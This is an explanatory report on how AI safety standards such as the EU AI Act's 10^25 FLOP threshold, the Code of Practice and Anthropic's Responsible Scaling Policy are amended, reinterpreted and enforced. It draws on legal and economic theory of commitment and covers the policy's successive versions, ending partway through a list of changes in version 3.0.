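# Procedures for amending and reinterpreting AI safety standards agreed between developers and regulators

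## What AI safety standards are made of and how they change

AI safety standards are written requirements for managing severe risks from advanced AI, such as help with building biological weapons or the loss of human control over a system. They include laws, voluntary codes, an authority's published interpretations of a law, and rules a developer sets for itself. These standards go out of date fast because the models they govern change within months. Developers and regulators must therefore decide who may rewrite a standard, who determines what it means, and what happens when they disagree.

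The earliest of these standards came from companies. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a document on how it would test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. Other developers followed with similar documents under different names, which this report calls company frameworks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish one. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of their commitments, includes a promise to define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below them. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR,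 the research organisation that first proposed such documents.

Law came later, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) began to apply a year later. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) on 10 July 2025. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and a developer that signs it, or one of its chapters, is called a signatory. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and by 2026 New York and Illinois had their own laws. Even so, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026.

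### Four layers of rules

Statutes form the top layer. A legislature enacts them, and generally only a legislature can change them, though it may authorize an agency to change particular details.

Codes and technical standards turn a statute's general duties into steps that a developer can follow. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code contains measures for doing so. The European Commission (2025) describes the Code as a temporary tool until the European standards bodies produce harmonised standards. These technical documents carry more legal weight because a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the Act. Following the Code is a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't create that presumption.

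Guidance, the third layer, is an authority's published statement of how it interprets a rule. The main example is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). These guidelines do not bind developers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that interprets the Act differently should expect to defend its interpretation.

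Company frameworks are the bottom layer, and the developer alone writes them. All twelve in METR's survey include a policy on updates.

The layers partly overlap. Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a developer that edits its framework also changes part of what the statute requires of it.

### One number, three ways to change it

A single number can show how change works across these layers. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs. For many large language models a simple formula approximates the total:

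C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Its developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, including model evaluations and incident reports. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer may contest this by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold.

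The most visible way to change the number is to amend the standard, which means changing its text. Every standard has an amendment rule, written or not, that determines who may change the text, by what steps and with whose consent. The rule for this threshold is in the third paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission must adjust the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a measure that the statute empowers it to adopt without a new law.

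That procedure is fairly light, but it has not yet changed the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

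Part of the difficulty is probably that people who agree the threshold is outdated disagree about whether to raise or lower it. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. One argument for lowering it is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules of this kind. A developer can also get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, or using more compute when the model answers. None of the threshold regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches any duty to the compute used when a model answers. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models while missing some dangerous ones, and raising or lowering it fixes only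 one of these problems.

The second route is reinterpretation, which changes what a standard is taken to require without changing its text. Article 51 refers to the cumulative computation used for a model's training but does not fully specify what counts towards it. The European Commission, in the annex to its guidelines, includes the compute a developer spends on generating private synthetic training data, even for discarded samples. It excludes the compute spent on safety evaluations, on failed experiments, and on training a "parent" model from which the developer then distils a smaller one by training it to imitate the parent.

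Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model that it never releases, and 6 × 10^24 to distil a smaller model from it. On the current reading, only the second figure counts for the smaller model, which stays under the threshold. If the Commission removed parent models from its list of exclusions, the smaller model's total would be 5.6 × 10^25, more than five times the threshold, without any change to the text of Article 51. The Commission has reserved the right to make such revisions, noting that the list may change as technology evolves.

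The AI Act gives no figure for when a model counts as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the Commission's draft guidelines, which proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, with the final version, which raised it to 10^23. The Commission raised it because the models below 10^23 among its reference examples came from academic and non-profit groups, which it did not think the Act should cover. Rewriting guidance therefore amends one layer of a standard and can reinterpret the layer above, which is one reason it is hard to settle whether a rule has "really changed".

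The third route is non-enforcement. The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. During that year the threshold applied, but no developer could be fined for ignoring it. The legislature planned this gap, but a shortage of staff can have a similar effect unintentionally. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the size of the unit that evaluates models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, did send its first formal requests for information on 24 August, soon after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

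Whether a model meets the threshold depends on its developer's estimate of the compute used. Developers choose the method of estimation, and the guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent, so a developer could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders that asked for the capacity to check what developers declare, including compute use.

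### Rules about rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary and secondary rules clarifies all this. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a society that has only primary rules, which are rules of conduct such as "do not steal" and "keep your promises". Its members have no way to settle doubts about whether something is a rule. Nobody can change a rule on purpose, so the rules shift only as slowly as custom does. And nobody has the authority to decide whether a person has broken one. Developed legal systems solve these problems with secondary rules, which are rules about the primary ones. Rules of recognition identify which rules count as law, rules of change empower someone to alter them, and rules of adjudication empower someone to apply them and settle disputes.

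The duty to evaluate a model above 10^25 FLOP is a primary rule. The Commission's power to amend that number is a rule of change, and the Court of Justice's authority to interpret the Act is a matter of adjudication. This report covers procedures for amending and reinterpreting AI safety standards, all of which are secondary rules. It does not assess whether a given threshold or test is a good one.

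Hart also explained why careful drafting cannot do away with interpretation. Every general term has clear cases and doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but whether it covers a toy car is open, and someone has to choose. Similarly, "computation used for training" plainly covers the main training run, but whether it covers computation used for the parent model is open.

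A standard can have detailed primary rules and hardly any secondary ones, as the Seoul commitments do. Their two-sentence rule of change provides that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" and that a company that changes course will give its reasons in public updates. The company needs nobody's consent to make the change. The commitments contain even less on adjudication. They name no one to decide whether a company has kept its word, and companies commit only to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing that.

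### Slow procedures and fast models

Most fields can live with slow procedures for changing their standards because the things they regulate also change slowly. A formal European standard often takes about three years from proposal to publication. By comparison, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If task length kept roughly tripling each year, it would grow about 27-fold in the three years needed to produce one standard.

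The EU has already had this problem with another part of the AI Act. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, depend on harmonised standards for their practical detail. Those standards were late, so in July 2026 the EU amended the statute to postpone the rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The recitals give the missing standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel thinks the general-purpose rules face the same problem. In a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, he expects hundreds of models to pass 10^25 in the next few years and argues that regulation cannot keep up.

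Regulators can respond by moving detail down to the faster layers. The Commission opened its consultation on the guidelines on 22 April 2025 and published the final text on 18 July, less than three months later. It consulted the public and showed the member states a draft, but it did not need either group's agreement. A company can revise its own framework even faster. The drawback is that fewer people can stop a bad change, and a quick procedure makes it as easy to weaken a rule as to keep it current.

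### Four questions to put to any procedure

The amendment rules of a statute, a code and a company's own policy can be compared by asking the same questions about each, even though the documents themselves look too different to compare directly. The answers for the 10^25 threshold show how this works.

1. Who may propose a change? Only the Commission can put forward the delegated act. France, Germany and outside experts could press for one, and did.
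2. Who can block it? Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can stop a delegated act by objecting. Developers have no veto.
3. How long does it take? Parliament and Council have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. Before that stage there is no deadline at all, because the Commission judges when a change has become necessary.
4. What applies if there is no agreement? The old number stays in force. This answer often matters more than the other three, since it determines who gains from delay: a party that is content with the existing text has no need to win the argument, and can simply wait.

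## Why promises about future rule changes are hard to keep

Since delay favours whoever likes the existing text, developers and regulators have a reason to settle in advance how it will change. For example, they could agree to review a threshold every year, or to exempt models already on the market from new duties. But either side may later have a good reason to go back on the agreement. This is known as a commitment problem. A party would gain by binding itself now, but nobody relies on its promise because everyone can see that it will have reason to break it later. Most of the research on such problems predates AI regulation, and its standard cases concern inflation, coal mines and the debts of English kings.

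### Plans that stop being the best plan

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the best-known version of the problem. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but if people do, its best response is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. Suppose the government announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believed this, they would not build, and the government would never have to leave houses unprotected. But people can predict that the government will protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams and levees.

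The argument needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in each period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the policy they expect in the second period as well as on the first. S is the welfare of society, and the functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people respond. A government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives takes x₁ as given and sets

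∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could choose both policies at the start, and stick to them, would set

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

A government making the best plan at the start accounts for how expected future policy affects what people do today. Once people have acted, a government free to choose again ignores that effect. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice at each date given what has already happened. A consistent policy is generally worse than the best plan made at the start. The two are the same only if expectations do not affect behaviour, or if the behaviour they affect does not matter.

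Their main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here u is unemployment, u* its normal rate, x inflation, xᵉ expected inflation and λ a positive constant. A government with discretion is always tempted to produce a little surprise inflation to lower unemployment. People learn to expect the inflation, so it no longer surprises them, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment.

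Promises about future rule changes can be hard to keep even when everyone acts in good faith. Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers know the effects of their actions and pursue an agreed goal, and say that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for the result to hold. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it holds even in a society of identical households. So the problem would remain even if developers and regulators wanted the same thing. A regulator may sincerely intend to keep an exemption, then honestly conclude two years later that it should be removed. Developers who foresee this will rely on the exemption less from the start.

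### Gaps in an agreement and who fills them

A contract cannot anticipate every relevant contingency, which makes it important who holds the rights of control, as UNSW's *What is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) explains. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (a different Hart from the legal philosopher) developed the formal theory of this problem in 1986. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) credits their paper with introducing the notions of control and power that other fields later took up. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990, according to a biographical account in *The Nobel Prize* (2025).

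In incomplete contract theory, the owner of an asset has residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Under a safety standard, the equivalent is the right to decide what the text doesn't settle, such as whether the compute used to train a parent model counts towards a threshold. A developer and a regulator can agree on every word of a standard and still have very unequal power, because one of them will decide the cases that neither foresaw.

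The other party risks hold-up, which happens when one side worsens the terms after the other has made an investment it cannot recover. Hart's lecture slides on the Nobel Prize website (2018) illustrate this with an investor who puts money into a coal mine in return for a share of future profit. The manager can then pay himself a large salary, or reinvest the profits and pay nothing back. The investor can protect herself by taking control rights, such as ownership of the mine.

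The same thing can happen with compliance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer can spend 7 on systems for testing and incident reporting that will return 10, perhaps because they win over cautious customers. The investment is worth 3 to the developer. Once it has spent the 7, however, it cannot recover that money, so it compares any new burden only with the 10 it still expects to receive. The regulator can therefore add burdens of up to 10 before the developer abandons the systems. Because the developer can foresee this, it invests only if it expects burdens of at most 3.

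Suppose the regulator would later add a burden of 6. The developer would keep its systems running, because it would still get 10 − 6 = 4 from them, but after its investment of 7 it would have lost 3 overall. If it knew this beforehand, it would not invest, and the regulator would get no systems at all. A promise to keep the burden at or below 3 would help both sides, but once the developer has spent the money, the regulator loses little by breaking the promise. Even the risk of a breach can deter the developer. If it thinks burdens of 2 and 6 are equally likely, it expects 4 on average, which is more than 3, so it does not invest.

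How serious this problem is for AI depends on how much of the investment the developer cannot recover. If the developer could recover 4 of its 7 by using the systems to comply with another country's rules, it would drop this regulator's standard once burdens passed 6. Test suites and staff are easier to move than a power station, so hold-up is probably a milder problem for AI developers than for the owners of nuclear plants. A US rule on "backfitting" partly protects those owners.

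The theory has also lost some support, including from Hart. According to VoxEU, he largely abandoned residual control rights in his later work because of an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They argued that parties who cannot describe future events, but can foresee what each outcome would be worth to them, could in principle design a contract that does as well as a complete one. This seems less of a problem here, because developers and regulators do not know what next year's models will be able to do and so can hardly foresee what a given rule will be worth to them.

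### When the developer can leave

Under a voluntary code, it may be the developer that goes back on its word. The EU's Code, for example, lets signatories withdraw freely.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that signing a code is worth 5 to a developer because it makes compliance with the underlying law easier to prove. If the regulator later tightens the code in a way that costs the developer 4, the developer stays because it is still 1 better off inside than outside. But if enforcement of the law is weak and officials seldom ask for proof, signing may be worth only 3. The same change would then make the developer 1 worse off inside than outside, so it would leave.

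The regulator can thus tighten the code only until the added burden outweighs the benefit of signing, whatever the code's amendment rule allows. A regulator that wants a stricter code has to enforce the underlying law first. Because developers can leave the code, each also has something like a veto over changes, even without a vote. The developers that value signing least can threaten to leave most credibly, and some of them may be the ones that most need supervision.

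Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, examined when voluntary promises work, using a game in which pairs of developers race for a large prize. In each round a developer acts safely or unsafely. Safety costs money and time, while an unsafe developer moves s times as fast but runs a risk p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies are doing well. Without any commitments or punishment, the outcome depends on the risk:

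- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), developers settle on safety, which is also best for them as a group.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), they settle on cutting corners, although they would do better as a group if all were safe.
- If p is below 1 − 1/s, cutting corners is best for the group as well.

With s = 1.5, the value in most of their simulations, the dilemma covers risks from about 33 to 78 per cent.

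Punishing every unsafe developer helps when risk is in the middle range but can suppress useful risk-taking when risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore let developers promise each other to act safely before they start. The promise holds only if both make it. If a developer promises and then cuts corners, its rival or an outside institution slows it down, but a developer that never promised goes unpunished. In the simulations, developers that took risks without promising safety prevailed when risk was low. In the middle range, unsafe behaviour was mostly less common than when every unsafe developer was punished, and the gain was clearest where punishment was inefficient. One reason is that developers willing to promise cut corners themselves if their rival refuses, so a developer can't gain an advantage over a careful rival by refusing. Some developers that promised and then cheated survived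 when punishing them also greatly slowed the punisher.

The model reasonably supports attaching sanctions to voluntary commitments, with two reservations. First, a disaster in the model destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed the public, cutting corners would be best overall in fewer cases. Second, the terms of the promise are fixed. A developer can keep or break the promise, but nobody can tighten it midway or leave because it was tightened.

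### Developers that want to be bound

Sometimes developers gain from a binding rule because it lets them trust one another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could work with two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Before either starts, the regulator announces safety floors, which are minimum safety levels for one or both of them, and the companies agree how to share the revenue. The generalist brings the model's safety up to β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Their payoffs are

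U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where δ is the generalist's share, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. The table gives results for r = c₀ = c₁ = 1 and an equal split of revenue.

| Safety floors | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
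| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second row shows the backfiring effect. Without floors, the generalist does half the safety work, because otherwise the product would be less safe and earn less. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can leave all the work to the specialist. Final safety falls slightly, and almost all the profit moves to the generalist. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split in which both companies get a share, this effect occurs under some floor that applies only to the specialist and is set just below the unregulated level of safety. A floor at or above that level cannot have this effect.

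In the third row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. They couldn't reach this result through a promise alone. If the generalist went first and invested 0.5, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75 and earn 0.313. The generalist would then earn 0.125, less than it gets with no agreement, so it would never go first. The floor prevents the specialist from stopping early. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason firms openly call for regulation.

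The result depends a good deal on the assumptions that customers pay in direct proportion to a product's safety, that costs rise with the square of the effort, and that both companies get nothing if either drops out. The proof that weak floors can backfire should still hold for steeper cost curves. The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is also small, so the example shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how much harm weak floors would do in practice.

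The crucial assumption for rule changes is that the regulator sets the floors first, enforces them strictly and never changes them. If it instead raised the specialist's floor from 1 to 1.2 after the generalist had invested, the specialist would still comply, because it would earn 0.11 by complying and nothing by dropping out. But it would have earned 0.188 with no regulation, so a specialist that expected the increase would have no reason to welcome the floors. A rule can therefore serve as a commitment device for developers only if the regulator can bind itself to keep it.

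### Why disclosure suffers

Most of the evidence for changing a standard comes from developers, and the prospect of a change affects what they are willing to reveal. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives more help with a dangerous task than anyone expected. A regulator that learns this has good reason to tighten the rules, and the developer that reported it will bear part of the burden. Good results can also lead to tighter rules. If a developer reports finishing its safety tests in two weeks when the rules allow six, the regulator may make two weeks the limit, which economists call the ratchet effect.

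A promise not to use reports in this way would encourage openness, but the regulator would want to break it after reading something alarming, and arguably it should. The alternative is to make disclosure compulsory. This works fairly well for results the regulator knows to ask about, because it can assume the worst if a developer withholds them. It works less well for results that only extra testing would reveal, because the developer usually decides which extra tests to run and how hard to push the model, and can avoid finding problems by testing less.

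A narrower promise is probably easier to keep. The regulator could promise not to penalise a developer for what it reports, but remain free to use that information to tighten the rules for everyone. Rivals would then share the cost of the new rule. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the developer would still be helping to bring about a rule that costs it money.

### The regress of amendment rules

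An agreement on how a standard may change can also be changed. If a code requires the consent of two thirds of its signatories for amendments, but a simple majority can replace that rule, the requirement protects nobody against a determined majority. The drafters can add a second clause that requires two thirds for any change to the first, but the second clause then needs the same protection. A clause that also covers changes to itself formally ends this regress, but a legislature with authority over the code can still override the whole document.

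Legislatures face the same difficulty, since an ordinary statute generally cannot prevent a later legislature from repealing it. In 1970 the US Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency informal procedures, with few requirements, for making rules on air pollution. Seven years later it replaced them with much more complex ones (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*). The EU also reversed an earlier decision when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. A company that had already paid to meet the original date could not hold the EU to it, so relaxing a rule can penalize early investment just as tightening one can.

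Amendment rules are still useful despite the regress, because each extra step they require takes time and makes a broken promise easier to see. But no text can guarantee that it will stay in force, so the parties need a reason outside the text to respect it.

### What can hold a rule-maker to its word

Seventeenth-century England is the classic case of a government that found such a reason. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. After a year he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and insisted on renewing it. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624, and repaid the lenders only in 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) traces what changed after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament removed James II and limited his successors' powers. The Crown now needed Parliament's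 consent to alter the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about half that by the end of the decade and 3 per cent by the 1730s.

A war with France explains why the government wanted to borrow so much, but not why lenders supplied more money at falling rates. North and Weingast conclude that lenders trusted the new arrangements. This is one country's history, and there were other changes, including the founding of the Bank of England and the use of particular taxes to back particular loans. The case is still useful for testing the usual replies to the commitment problem.

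Reputation is the simplest reply: a government that cheats its lenders will find it harder to borrow again. Suppose breaking a promise brings a one-off gain G but loses V in every later period, and the government values each period at a fraction δ of the one before. It keeps its word only if

G ≤ δV / (1 − δ)

With V = 1 and δ = 0.9, a good reputation is worth 9. If a crisis cuts δ to 0.5, the reputation is worth only 1. This fits North and Weingast's report that rulers tended to break their promises during expensive wars, when their survival was in doubt and they gave little weight to the future. A developer that fears losing a race, or a government in a security emergency, may reason the same way, so reputation is likely to fail when a safety commitment matters most.

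Vetoes held up better in England. Parliament represented the Crown's lenders and could block changes that hurt them. The Crown accepted this because in return it got enough tax revenue to fight France. North and Weingast call such an arrangement self-enforcing, because each main party still has reason to respect it after the bargain is made. The credible threat of removing another king also helped.

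It is less clear who should hold a veto over an AI safety standard, because the English lenders were protecting their own money, while a safety standard mainly protects people who take no part in negotiating it. A veto for developers would protect them against hold-up, but it would also let them block a tightening that the public needs. If someone acting for the public also had a veto, the two sides could deadlock, leaving the old text in force. A veto can also weaken over time, as the Crown's check on Parliament did when the Crown lost power in the later eighteenth century.

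Courts can hold a government to a text if the government cannot dismiss the judges. They are less helpful where the text has a gap, because the judge who fills it in effect holds the residual control rights. They can do little to enforce a promise that its maker may lawfully revise at any time, such as a company's purely voluntary policy. Courts can usually decide more easily whether a regulator followed the required steps than whether its decision was wise.

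Supermajority rules make every amendment harder to pass, good or bad. Under a two-thirds rule with twelve voting members, any five can block an amendment. That protects the text, but it does not stop anyone from reinterpreting it or failing to enforce it. It may even make both more tempting, since they become the easiest ways to change what the standard does.

### Procedure as a means of control

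Much of administrative law consists of steps an agency must take before it can change a rule, such as publishing a proposal and inviting comments. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that politicians write many of these steps to keep control over policy they have delegated to an agency. Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, a set of student notes, gives three ways this works. An agency that must collect and publish politically relevant information is easier to threaten with sanctions. Constituents and courts do some of the enforcement. Procedures also make it harder for an agency to pursue a policy that well-placed groups oppose. McCubbins and colleagues' 1989 article describes such procedures as an advance agreement among legislators and the president that limits later opportunism by any of them.

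If they are right, the choice of procedure also affects which changes happen. A requirement to consult developers before every amendment gives them early warning and a chance to object, which makes tightening the rules slower and more expensive. A requirement to publish incident data gives outside critics evidence they can use to demand stricter rules. Either provision could affect where a threshold is set in five years, even though neither mentions one.

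Evidence is mixed on whether procedures reliably control what an agency later decides. Steven Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) tested this on a reform of US Medicare payments to doctors. If the comment process had worked as a tool of control, the agency should have listened most to the doctors the reform was meant to benefit. Instead, it responded more to doctors who expected lower fees. Balla adds that Congress may still have had influence by other means. This suggests that drafters of AI standards who design a consultation to favour one group can't count on it having that effect.

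### Rules too rigid to follow the evidence

Making a promise more believable also makes mistakes in it harder to correct. The economist Milton Friedman proposed that a central bank increase the money supply by the same percentage every year. Nobody could accuse a bank that followed this rule of creating surprise inflation. But according to a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, the public's demand for cash varies, so the rule would nearly always supply too much or too little.

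Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are simple enough for everyone to notice a breach, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new rules on taxes and money take effect only two years after Congress passes them, which would be a very long delay for AI.

Their argument allows for a policy that varies with circumstances, as long as the rule sets out in advance what happens in each. For example, a standard could specify that a certain test result triggers a certain duty. The rule then follows the evidence without giving anyone discretion. This works well when people can describe the evidence beforehand, but with AI they often can't. The test that would reveal next year's most worrying capability may not exist yet, in which case someone has to decide what the standard should require.

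An exception for emergencies has a similar weakness, because somebody must decide what counts as one. If the regulator decides alone, it can escape its promise by declaring an emergency, but if developers have to agree, they can block a quick response to a real danger. One compromise is to let the regulator act at once but make the measure expire after a few months unless a second body confirms it. The regulator would have those months to present its evidence, and developers would bear the extra burden for no longer than that unless the measure was confirmed.

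## How companies amend their own safety frameworks

A promise about future rule changes is easiest to undo when whoever made it also controls how it can be changed, as every developer with its own safety framework does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of these frameworks and the most often revised, with nine versions in less than three years, so it offers the fullest record of a developer rewriting its own standard.

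### Who may change Anthropic's policy

Under Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The board of directors decides whether to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect some of the directors. The trustees cannot veto a change, and their influence probably comes more from their power over board seats than from their advice. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, a supermajority of investors could change the arrangement that gives the trustees this power.

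Anthropic has to publish a new version of its safety framework by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It does not have to give advance notice or ask anyone outside the company.

One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, can propose changes to the policy, decide how to interpret it and, together with the chief executive, approve the company's assessments of its own risks. As a check on this, staff can report a suspected breach to another executive, or to a board member if it concerns the officer. An outside reviewer also examines, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

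Anthropic's October 2024 review shows how easily a developer can miss a deadline in its own safety policy, judge the lapse harmless, and then extend the deadline. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced the tasks it used to test whether a model could act autonomously, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. Version 2.0 of the policy lengthened the interval between tests to six months and removed the ambiguity. Anthropic had a reasonable case for the longer interval, since the short one led to rushed tests.

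### Nine versions in three years

Versions 1 and 2 of the policy used if-then rules. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as give serious help with building a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to its early models. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

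The table lists the versions and whether each came with a redline, a copy marked up to show every change from the previous version. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how developers report such changes, lists redlines for five of the eight revisions.

| Version | Effective | Main changes | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | n/a |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less prescriptive tests and safeguards; full assessments every six months instead of three | No |
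| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more duty to define tests for the next level in advance | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Yes |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite | No |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Yes |
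| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The trustees may request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers | Yes |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Another change to the AI research threshold; fewer staff see fully unredacted risk reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Yes |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that the company first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. Anthropic's reason was that its main scenarios for harm did not depend on a few skilled employees stealing a model. Holden Karnofsky, who led the next rewrite, writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that some people believed the standard was meant to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights,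 while others had a lower bar in mind. He thinks the higher bar was unrealistic in the time available. The amendment settled this disagreement in favour of the less demanding interpretation.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell an amendment from a clarification. Version 3.0 set the threshold at the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. That threshold is harder to reach, because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress. Anthropic now gives the example of a year in which developers use 3 times as much compute and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. Doubling the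 rate of progress would mean making two 9-fold gains in one year, or an 81-fold gain.

Version 3.4 then addressed a case in which progress without AI tools would have slowed to half its old rate, but the tools double it. Progress therefore continues at the old rate, with half of it now depending on AI. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and here the rate of progress is steady. The choice is defensible, but it affects which models trigger stricter duties, and Anthropic made it after it had begun to apply the threshold.

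### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, found several other reductions:

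- Protection of model weights against state-backed thieves, at a level that the think tank RAND labels Security Level 4, became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises it on its own.
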